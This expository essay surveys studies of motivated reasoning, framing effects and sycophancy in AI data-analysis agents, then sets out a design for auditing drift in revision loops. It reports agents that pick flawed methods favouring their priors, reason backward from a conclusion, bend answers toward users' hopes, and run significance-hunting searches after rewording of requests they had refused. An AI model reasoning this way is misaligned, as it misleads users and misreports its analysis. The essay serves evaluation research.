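### Three claims about a changed conclusion

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, distinguishes three claims that need increasingly strong evidence. The first is that there is a framing effect, meaning the model's conclusion changes when the data are described differently but the numbers stay the same. Showing this only requires comparing the conclusions under two descriptions. The second is that the framing effect is prior-aligned, meaning the conclusion moves toward what the model already believed. Showing this also requires measuring that belief separately. The third is that the model engages in motivated reasoning, meaning it selectively searches for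 or uses evidence in a way that favours the conclusion it already leaned toward. Showing this requires a record of the analysis itself.

A prior-aligned effect can be perfectly sound. Bayes' rule can be written as

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a study's results are four times as likely if an exposure causes cancer. Someone who gave the claim a 50% chance moves from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. Someone who gave it a 2% chance moves from 1:49 to 4:49, or about 8%. Both have given the study the same weight, but one now thinks the exposure causes cancer and the other does not. A reasoner who knows that alcohol causes some cancers should therefore need less evidence against alcohol than against a vaccine.

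This may still be unhelpful to a user who wants to know what one dataset shows. If the agent's answer already includes its background beliefs and the user then adds the same beliefs, they are counted twice.

Selective search is harder to identify, because a biased analyst and an honest one with a strong prior may write the same report. The essay *Ideological Bayesians* argues that even correct updating can produce predictable bias if what people see influences which questions they ask. Experiments on people have the same difficulty, which Thaler (2020) addressed in *The Fake News Effect* by telling participants that the answer to a question was above or below the median of their own beliefs. Participants should have considered both messages equally likely, so neither gave a Bayesian any reason to trust or distrust its source. Their trust nevertheless showed politically motivated reasoning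 on topics such as immigration and crime.

### The same numbers under different labels

Yang tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each received synthetic data and chose its own analysis, and could write code and fit any number of models. The same numbers appeared under three labels, and the correct answer was always yes.

| Question | Unexpected label | Neutral label | Expected label | True value in the data |
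|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exposure cause pharyngeal (throat) cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Did manipulation change the winner's margin by more than 0.5 points? | United States | Country X | Venezuela | About 0.9 points |
| Is the attacker more likely than not to achieve decisive success? | China against Taiwan | State A against State B | Turkey against Cyprus | 58% |

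To measure the agents' beliefs, Yang asked them in separate sessions which of two claims was more likely. Three pairs of claims, two orders, nine versions of the question and three phrasings gave 162 comparisons per agent in each domain. A standard model for paired comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, then assigned each claim a strength θ such that

probability of choosing claim j over claim k = e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θₖ)

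A difference of 2, for example, means that the agent picks the stronger claim about 88% of the time. The agents ranked the claims as the table's labels suggest, except that GPT-5.6 Sol considered the neutral military scenario the least likely. These relative strengths show which claim an agent finds more likely but not the probability it gives either one, so they cannot show how far Bayes' rule would have moved its conclusion.

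The main experiment combined three domains, ten versions of each dataset, three labels, four agents and five repetitions, for a total of 1,800 runs. In all three domains, the agents as a group answered yes most often under the expected label and least often under the unexpected one. The largest gaps were in medicine, where the share of yes answers was 84 percentage points higher for alcohol than for vaccination with Claude, 70 points higher with Gemini and 88 points higher with GLM. With 50 runs per label, gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to random variation. Across the 12 combinations of agent and domain, larger differences in prior belief tended to go with larger differences in the conclusions.

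Because the correct answer was always "yes", the expected label made the agents more accurate. The main experiment alone therefore could not show whether the same beliefs would lead agents to report effects that do not exist.

### Reversing the data

Yang answered this with a second version of the medical task. In both versions, the right method was to adjust for characteristics recorded before the exposure, such as earlier doctor visits. The data also included doctor visits and medications recorded after it. Adjusting for these is a mistake because the exposure may have caused them, in which case adjusting can distort its estimated effect.

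In the main design, the exposure was harmful and the flawed adjustment made the harm look smaller. In the reversed design, the exposure had no effect and the flawed adjustment could make it look harmful. The same mistake therefore supported the agents' expectations about vaccines in the main design and about alcohol in the reversed one. The reversed design added 600 runs. Each cell below gives the alcohol figure first and the vaccination figure second.

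| Agent | Preferred the flawed adjustment, main design | Preferred the flawed adjustment, reversed design | Commands after first correct analysis, main design | Commands after first correct analysis, reversed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% | 1.1 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% | 16.0 / 19.2 | 17.6 / 14.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% | 1.9 / 4.2 | 3.7 / 3.2 |
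| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5.0 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 5.1 |

Claude preferred the flawed adjustment in 66% of vaccine runs in the design where it reduced the apparent harm, and in none where it would have created apparent harm. For Gemini and GLM, the difference between the two labels changed direction between the designs. The result of an analysis thus seems to have influenced whether the agent accepted the method. An agent might have an honest reason to treat vaccines differently, such as a belief that vaccinated people see doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses, but that belief would favour the same adjustment in both designs.

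However, Claude did not also use the flawed adjustment to find harm from alcohol when there was none, so its results fit a specific reluctance to blame vaccines and a general defence of its beliefs equally well. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

The command counts are weaker evidence of bias. A surprising result is more likely to come from an error, so a careful analyst would also spend longer checking it. The differences in the reversed design are also small for Claude and GLM. Extra checking becomes a bias when the analyst keeps a method because of the answer it gives, and the preferred adjustments show this more directly.

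The flawed adjustment also can't explain all of the gaps. Gemini said yes 70 percentage points less often for vaccination in the main design but preferred the flawed adjustment in only 8% of those runs. In the reversed design, Claude never preferred the flawed adjustment and reported nearly the same average odds ratio under every label, but it still said yes in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccine runs. The agents must often have interpreted similar estimates differently, and an honest Bayesian with the same priors might do that too.

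Those interpretations were sometimes wrong. The correct answer in the reversed design was always no, but Gemini answered yes in 46% of alcohol runs and 2% of vaccine runs. GLM answered yes in 74% and 18%, respectively.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the main exception. It ranked the medical claims in the same order as the other models, but the label did not affect its yes-or-no answers in the main medical task or the military one. In the election task, the label had only a limited effect. Yang read the model's reasoning and found that it often applied one fixed rule whether or not the results agreed with its beliefs. This made it consistent but not always accurate. In the reversed design, it wrongly answered yes in 26% of vaccine runs, 32% of alcohol runs and 40% of runs with exposure X.

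### Giving the agent less room to choose

If agents use their freedom to reach the conclusion they expect, clearer instructions should reduce the effect. Yang tested this with GLM on the main medical design, using two revised versions of the instructions. The first added a sentence specifying that the goal was to estimate the total causal effect. The second kept that sentence and also made clear that the later doctor visits and medications came after the exposure.

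| Instructions | Yes for vaccination | Yes for alcohol | Gap | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points | 0.41 |
| Goal stated | 28% | 100% | 72 points | 0.33 |
| Goal and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 points | 0.15 |

The gap in estimates fell by nearly two thirds and the gap in conclusions by about two fifths, so clearer instructions seem to have affected how GLM calculated the odds ratio more than what it concluded from it. The remaining 54-point gap in conclusions could come from a strong prior, continued selective analysis or both. This test covered one agent, and the others may respond differently.

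To give clear instructions, a user must also already know the right analysis. In open-ended research it may be unknown, which gives agents much more freedom. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 runs in which agents carried out whole research projects based on published papers. Nobody told the agents which conclusion to reach, but in 39.2% of runs the agent reasoned backward from the conclusion it intended to draw. In 60.8% of runs, it left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

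In the most common failure, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but did not revise its conclusion. An AI judge with access to the code and logs produced these figures and agreed fairly well with experts on 50 runs. Fei and colleagues have less confidence in labels that depend on judging how an agent thinks, including the one behind the 82.5% figure. They also did not classify runs by whether the agents' conclusions leaned in a particular direction.

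### Opposed personas over ten rounds

In the experiments described so far, any preference came from the model. Researchers can also assign the model a preference, which makes the direction of drift easier to study but does not show what the model would have done without that preference.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used prompts to give copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 opposite beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all the earlier results in view, and then chose one of its 100 models to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question.

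In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs obtained nearly identical results, but the gap between them grew over the following rounds on all four questions. It widened again at the end, because the agents chose reports that fitted their assigned beliefs better than their average tenth-round result did. This is drift over repeated revision. A tendency shared by all the agents could not explain the gap, as in the mirrored tests of sycophancy.

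Two agents found the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare, but their reasoning about it differed. The agent assigned anti-immigration beliefs treated the link as evidence for its view. The agent assigned pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them in its next models. Either response might be reasonable, but the assigned belief helped to determine whether the agent questioned the result.

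One important choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses of the number of immigrants already in a country usually gave negative results, while analyses of new arrivals more often gave positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using new arrivals. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real link with immigration, the two groups still reached different conclusions, although the gap was smaller.

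Reading the final reports would have revealed little of this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they saw. The experts often disagreed with one another. They also saw structured summaries rather than the code, so they may have missed some errors.

The history in the prompt may also have made agents more likely to persist with their approach. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave search agents a record of ten steps along a dead end or an equally long record of neutral searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive strategy in 87% of runs after the neutral record and 23.5% after the dead end. Seven of the other eight models also switched less often after the dead end, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The dead-end records contained no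 preferred conclusion, so an agent can persist with an approach without trying to defend a belief.

Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the many others that an analyst could have obtained from the same data. Their m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

If 2% of acceptable analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. In a comparison of human researchers' results on immigration with 4,392 analyses by agents, 13.5% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, whereas choosing at random among the agents' analyses would give about 5%. The m-value depends on who produces the comparison set, so a biased result can look typical if all the agents avoid the same unwelcome analysis.

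### When an assigned belief has little effect

Assigned beliefs do not always change the results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on the same immigration question, with 20 runs per condition. Telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy changed their choice of methods but barely changed their average estimates. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

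Several differences between the studies could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. In the first study's pool of analyses, 71% of the estimates were negative, so an anti-immigration belief may have had little left to change. The first study also required a single final choice from 100 models, which allowed more selection, and it used a different Claude model. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found large effects on other data, where the share of runs that supported a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between opposed personas.

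Alizadeh and colleagues also tested an explicit instruction to seek confirmation. The agents had to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent and instruction | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, ordinary | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, seek confirmation | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
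| Codex, ordinary | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, seek confirmation | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

When Claude Code was told to select favourable results, its conclusions changed far more than its estimates. Someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the instruction had almost no effect. The change shows that Claude followed the instruction, not that it preferred those results itself.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary instruction, 11 of Claude's 20 plans stated in advance a rule for what would count as support, compared with 8 under the instruction to seek confirmation. But at least six of those eight runs ended in support, while none of the 11 ordinary runs with a rule did. Missing rules can therefore explain only part of the change, and Claude must also have used easier rules or applied them differently.

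A conclusion can change even when the agent does no analysis. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, gave a model finished statistics and asked for a written report. When the data showed a clear effect, an AI judge found no wrong conclusions in 30 reports written after a neutral request, but 29 after a request to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses. The conclusion did not always move the way the user asked. When the study was too small to be informative and the user asked for signs of significance, the judge marked all 30 reports as wrong, mostly because they presented the result as good evidence of no effect.

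### Users who hope for a result

Real users seldom assign a persona, but they often mention what they expect. Xiao and Yu had agents search a small collection of fictional documents, sometimes after a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The suggestion lowered accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster model. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

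*Failing to Falsify* (2026) distinguishes bias in selecting evidence from bias in judging it, and Sol's errors came from selection. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Sol's searches returned a document supporting the right answer 41 percentage points less often. Sol never adopted the user's answer in the 66 runs where it opened such a document. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence but still gave the user's answer in 45% of those runs.

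Sol's result is striking because the same model was the least affected by its own beliefs in Yang's experiment. Resistance to one source of bias evidently does not guarantee resistance to another. However, the search tool may explain Sol's result. If Sol typed the suggested name into a keyword search, the tool would return more documents about that name even if the model had no preference for it. Xiao and Yu also note that their test cannot separate confirmation bias from sycophancy.

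Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading answer helped some, including Sol. GLM-5 became 30.1 points more accurate, although it opened opposing documents only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax opened them 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate, so opening more opposing documents does not by itself correct a conclusion.

The pressure also exists outside the laboratory. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff analyse A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different groups of users. Staff usually hope the new version wins. In some sessions the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results, and users asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant effect.

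If a change has no effect and each weekly test has a 5% chance of a false positive, checking four separate weeks will turn up at least one significant result about 19% of the time. Allowing the week to start on any day raises that chance further. The agent can run in seconds a search that once took an analyst hours. Daley and colleagues' account shows that this problem occurs in practice, but they do not report how often.

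An agent may refuse an openly improper request to search for significant results, yet run the same search when the request is worded differently. Balani and Panda describe an earlier study by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed published datasets with little or no effect. Both agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling this scientific misconduct. When the researchers presented the search as a way to report uncertainty, the agents tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates, especially where the research design left more choices open.

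## Measuring drift and noise across repeated runs

Separating drift from noise takes many runs, but two reasonable ways of summarising those runs may rank the models in opposite orders.

### The share of error that comes from variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will tend to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. They gave models the same task many times, divided the error into squared bias and variance, and defined

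error-incoherence = variance / total error

Over a set of questions, the score is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors. A score of 0 means every run makes the same error. A score of 1 means the average answer is right but individual runs vary around it.

The ratio measures how much of a system's error comes from variation, not how much its answers vary. In the bill example, the loop that scattered around the right forecast scores 37.2 / 37.2 = 1. The loop that scattered around 50% varied just as much but scores 37.2 / 137.2 = 0.27, because its bias adds to the denominator. The loop that drifted down to 50% scores 2 / 102, or 0.02.

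Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. Each model answered every multiple-choice question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, the researchers recorded which unit tests each attempted fix passed. They also asked open-ended questions about safety. These had no single right answer, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied in meaning.

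In all of these tests, error-incoherence or variance was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To account for this, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence on both GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, although the two halves had similar scores.

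This does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when several answers happen to be about equally likely. When Hägele and colleagues raised reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which also suggests that length itself is not the cause.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose slightly on the hardest ones. In a separate test with small models trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell faster.

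### When accurate models get high scores

Dividing by total error can make a very good model look bad. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, pointed out that a model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. The essay also disputed the paper's claims about model size, but accepted that the paper could honestly have reported that incoherence rises with task length.

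Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the ratio measures the makeup of errors, which is separate from the error rate. He called the ratio's relationship with model size complex and its relationship with task length "extremely robust". In a revised summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error incoherence" and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent.

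*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) raised a more specific objection about the tests of model size, in which each multiple-choice answer is a single letter. The calculation gives the chosen option a probability of almost 1 and each of the others about 10⁻¹², then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all the answers. Suppose a model picks A eight times out of nine and B once. The average logarithm is about −3.1 for A and −24.6 for B, so after rescaling, A has a probability of almost exactly 1. If A is right, the bias nearly vanishes and the calculation counts all the error as variance.

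For answers of this kind, the score on one question is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − share of answers on the most common option) / (1 − share of answers on the right option)

Graham and colleagues made up four sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. The last column below adds the flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

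| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Error-incoherence | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 11% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 11% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 67% |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, but the accurate one gets the maximum score and the one that is nearly always wrong gets a low score. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all three options also scores lower than the accurate one.

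A different way of averaging would not solve this. With squared error, the first two models would score 0.89 and 0.11. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its squared error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). The ratio of variance to squared error is then p, the model's accuracy.

The effect persists over a whole set of questions. Suppose a small model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gives the same wrong answer to 30, and answers the other ten correctly 80% of the time. In an average run, 2 of its 100 answers differ from its most common answer to that question and 32 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 2 / 32 = 0.06. A larger model always gets 92 right, always gives the same wrong answer to three, and answers the other five correctly 80% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 1 / 4 = 0.25. The larger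 model departs from its most common answers half as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is four times as high.

Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original data for the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families of open models. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, error-incoherence was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. In all three families, four other measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest: the entropy of the answers (a measure of spread), the rate at which two answers disagree, the flip rate, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. These four measures showed the same pattern on GPQA.

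These alternatives measure noise better, but accuracy affects them too, in the opposite direction. If a model nearly always gives the right answer, its answers can rarely differ between runs. The falling measures therefore show that larger models' answers vary less, but they don't show that the remaining errors are more consistent.

The objection applies most directly to the claim that larger models are more incoherent on hard multiple-choice questions. It explains the results on length less well. Accuracy is lower on questions that need longer reasoning, which by itself would tend to lower the ratio, and shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate when compared. In the tests of length, newer reasoning models also gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter, and the SWE-bench and open-ended tests used other calculations. Sohl-Dickstein's reply to the February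 essay does not address the problem with averaging logarithms.

Both papers compare separate answers to the same question rather than successive versions of one answer. We therefore cannot tell from a larger share of variance after long reasoning whether four rounds of revision add noise, reduce it or move the answers in one direction.

### Scatter within a framing and movement between framings

Error-incoherence can also count a predictable effect as noise. If one of Hägele and colleagues' ten sets of worked examples always pushed a model toward option B, the calculation would count that push as variance. Similarly, someone who pooled a model's answers to users who hoped for opposite answers could mistake sycophancy for random variation.

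Graham and colleagues separated drift from noise in a small experiment with 29 models and 20 questions, most of them factual. They asked each question in three versions, one neutral and two with cues that had no bearing on the answer. When the question was whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, the user hoped for a yes in one cued version and a no in the other. Each model answered each version 20 times, and a judge model sorted each model's 60 answers to a question into groups whose positions were incompatible with one another.

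They measured the spread of the answers over these groups as the entropy

H(G) = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. It is zero if all the answers take the same position and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. If V is the framing, the total divides into two parts:

H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G | V)

The first part, I(G;V), is the extra spread that appears when answers to the three framings are pooled, which Graham and colleagues call directed. The second part, H(G | V), is the average spread among answers to the same framing, and they call this spread undirected.

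Suppose a model's answer is yes in 10 of 20 runs with the neutral question, 15 of 20 when the user hopes for a yes, and 5 of 20 when the user hopes for a no. Half of the 60 answers are yes, so H(G) is 0.693. The spread within the three framings is 0.693, 0.562 and 0.562, which averages 0.606. The directed part is therefore 0.693 − 0.606 = 0.087.

Every frontier model's answers expressed a single position on at least 17 of the 20 questions. Answers varied much more in versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code. Wherever answers varied appreciably, the undirected part of the variation was several times as large as the directed part. Graham and colleagues conclude that most of the variation was scatter, not movement caused by the cues.

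That can be true even when a cue has a large effect. In the invented example, the user's hope raises the share of yes answers from 25% to 75%, yet the undirected part is seven times the directed part. The experiment also used a different pair of cues for each question, and only a few of them expressed what the user hoped for. Its average is therefore weak evidence about sycophancy in particular.

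The directed part also has no sign, so it cannot show whether the model moved toward or away from what each user hoped for. If every framing pushed the answers toward yes by the same amount, the directed part would be zero despite the drift. Random variation also inflates it slightly, producing an average of about 0.017 on its own with two positions, three framings and 60 answers. To measure drift, researchers need the signed average change under each framing.

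### Repeating runs or adding questions

A revision experiment has at least two sources of variation. Runs on the same question differ from one another, and the average result differs between questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction variance and data variance, which add up to the total variance. More runs per question reduce only the prediction variance, so researchers need more questions to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

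In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated both parts for 16 models on 99 programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Five runs on one problem therefore gave much less information than one run on each of five problems.

For the median model, the correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.744. By the earlier formula for correlated runs, five runs are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Treating all five as independent makes the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by 14% relative to a single run. These figures come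 from one benchmark with relatively little randomness in word choice, so other tasks may gain more from repetition.

When two models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones, subtracting one score from the other cancels the shared difficulty. Wang found that the remaining variation usually comes more from differences between runs than from the choice of questions, so repeated runs become more useful. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, pairing and averaging reduced the difference needed for a significant result between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

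### An audit of a revision loop

Suppose a company wants to know whether its assistant revises answers toward what users hope to hear. It collects 100 yes-or-no questions that a careful writer could answer either way. For each question, the assistant writes 40 first drafts without any information about the user. The company's auditors then randomly assign 20 drafts to a user who hopes for a yes and 20 to a user who hopes for a no. They tell the assistant which answer the user hopes for, and it revises each draft for four rounds.

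A judge scores the first and last versions on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 1 (a firm yes). The auditors keep every draft, correct or not, which avoids the selection artefact that comes from revising only correct answers.

Two control arms start from the same drafts. In the polish-only arm, the assistant learns what the user hopes for but is asked only to improve the wording. In the re-asking arm, the assistant gets the question again, with no critique or mention of the user. Each arm has 100 × 2 × 20 = 4,000 runs. The average changes below are invented.

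| Arm | User hopes for yes | User hopes for no | Pull toward the user's hope | Common shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and rewriting | +0.12 | −0.08 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| Polishing only | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| Re-asking | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The last two columns come from

pull = (change when the user hopes for yes − change when the user hopes for no) / 2

common shift = (change when the user hopes for yes + change when the user hopes for no) / 2

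In the revision arm, the pull is (0.12 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.10 and the common shift is (0.12 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.02. The assistant moves answers by an average of 0.10 toward what the user hopes for. Polishing produces a pull of 0.03, so rewriting with the user's hope in view accounts for 0.03 of the 0.10, and asking for critique adds the other 0.07. Re-asking produces the same common shift as revision, so there is no sign that critique makes answers lean toward yes regardless of what the user hopes for.

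An audit that tested only users who hope for a yes would have reported a drift of +0.12 without separating the two effects. The common shift can also reflect the limits of the scale, since drafts that already score near 1 have more room to fall than to rise.

### How precise the audit is

The pull of 0.10 is an average over 100 questions, and other questions might have given a different result. Suppose the change has a standard deviation of 0.30 among runs with the same question and the same user. Suppose also that the true pull has a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions. Each question's measured pull is half the difference between two averages of 20 runs, so its variance is

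0.20² + 0.30² / (2 × 20) = 0.04 + 0.00225 = 0.04225

The standard error of the average pull is √(0.04225 / 100), or about 0.02, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.14. The auditors can estimate the standard error without knowing the two standard deviations in advance by calculating one pull for each question and dividing the standard deviation of the 100 values by 10.

An analyst who treated all 4,000 runs as independent would instead calculate a standard error of 0.30 / √4000, or about 0.005. This is right for a claim about these 100 questions only, but it ignores the differences between questions, so it is wrong for a claim about how the assistant treats questions of this kind.

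The mistake would not change the conclusion about the pull, but it could change the conclusion about the common shift. With a standard error of 0.005, a common shift of 0.02 is four standard errors from zero and looks like clear evidence of a lean toward yes. If the common shift varies between questions as much as the pull does, its real standard error is about 0.02, and a shift of that size could easily be due to chance. *MARO* (2026), which evaluates systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, avoids this mistake by comparing systems question by question and using standard errors that account for the grouping of runs.

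Spending the same number of runs on more questions would make the audit more precise.

| Questions | Runs per question and user | Total runs | Standard error of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 200 | 40,000 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.015 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 0.008 |

Using ten times as many questions, with two runs each, would cut the standard error by more than half, while running the original questions ten times as often would barely reduce it. New questions may cost more to write than extra runs cost to generate, so the best design depends on the budget. Each combination of question and user still needs at least two runs, because we can't tell from a single run how much of the variation is noise.

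Twenty runs per question and user also let the auditors examine individual questions. If the pulls are normally distributed with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20, about 31% of questions have a pull in the opposite direction. For example, the assistant might give way on matters of opinion but become more critical on medical questions. The average would still be right, but a user who asks mainly medical questions would get the wrong impression from it.

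The auditors should also score the intermediate versions to see whether the pull is levelling off. If the average pull after each of the four rounds is 0.053, 0.080, 0.093 and 0.100, each round adds about half as much as the one before. The pull equation from the section on resting points then predicts a limit of about 0.107, so further rounds would do little more harm. If the pull instead grew by 0.025 in every round, it would also reach 0.100 after four rounds, but with no sign of a limit.

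### Keeping the judge blind

All of these numbers depend on the judge's scores. If the text given to the judge shows that the user hopes for a yes, the judge may score an ambiguous answer as closer to yes. If this moved the scores of final versions by 0.05 toward the answer the user hopes for, the measured pull would be 0.05 too high, and adding questions or runs would not correct it.

The judge should therefore see the question and the answer, but not the user's hope, the arm or the round number. Graham and colleagues similarly showed their judge only the neutral wording of each question. *MARO* describes earlier research in which irrelevant details about an answer changed judges' verdicts, usually without the judges mentioning those details, so telling a judge to ignore the user's hope is not a safe substitute for hiding it.

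The answer may still reveal what the user wanted, for instance by opening with "I know this isn't what you were hoping for". The auditors could have a program delete such sentences before scoring, but this might also change how firm the answer seems. The re-asking arm partly checks the blinding. Its drafts have an assigned user, but the assistant never learns what that user hopes for, so the true pull is zero. If this arm's scores show a clear pull, the judge or the scoring program probably has access to the assignment.

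Some judge biases cancel out in this design. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. If the judge scores longer answers higher and revision makes every answer longer, scores would rise by the same amount for both users, adding to the common shift but leaving the pull unchanged. The polish-only arm helps detect this if polishing lengthens answers as much as revision does. Scoring the versions in random order prevents a preference for early or late positions from looking like a change over rounds.

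Random errors by the judge matter much less. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the pull would rise only from 0.0206 to 0.0207. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging reduces variation from questions, prompt wordings and repeated runs, but not the effect of fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method. The auditors have to repeat the scoring with a different judge to see how much the choice of judge matters.

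In their main test, Graham and colleagues had a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read 20 answers to the same question and group those that were compatible. To check the judge, they shuffled the answers and ran it again. It gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the judge's verdicts equally often. The judge also sorted 87 artificial sets of answers without error, including sets in which only one answer in 20 differed from the rest.

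These checks are good evidence that the judge can recognise clear contradictions. They are weaker evidence that it has no bias, because both judges are Claude models and may share the same preferences. The researchers also compared the judge with an automatic method that groups texts by similarity. That method split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but it found an average of 6.3 groups per set, against the judge's 1.5. It must also have split many sets that contained only one position, so its agreement with the judge adds little evidence.

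Judges from different developers can share mistakes too. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and much of the rest was common to all the models. Combining the models' ratings made them agree even less with what students had learned. A panel of judges in the audit would have the same problem if they all read hedged answers as a no. The auditors should therefore also have people score a sample of the answers without knowing which user or arm each came from.

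## What the distinction means for overseeing self-refining agents

An audit can show that an agent's answers drift, scatter or both, and each problem needs its own remedy. For common failures, Cai and colleagues list remedies that should help and others that would probably waste money. When sampled answers differ but the right one keeps recurring, they suggest a majority vote. When every sample contains the same arithmetic slip, they suggest running the calculation as code, since more samples would only repeat the error.

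They offer these pairings as a hypothesis. In one published result they cite, majority voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on commonsense questions. Voting may have helped less on the commonsense questions because more of the errors were consistent, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show that.

### Repeated runs and majority votes

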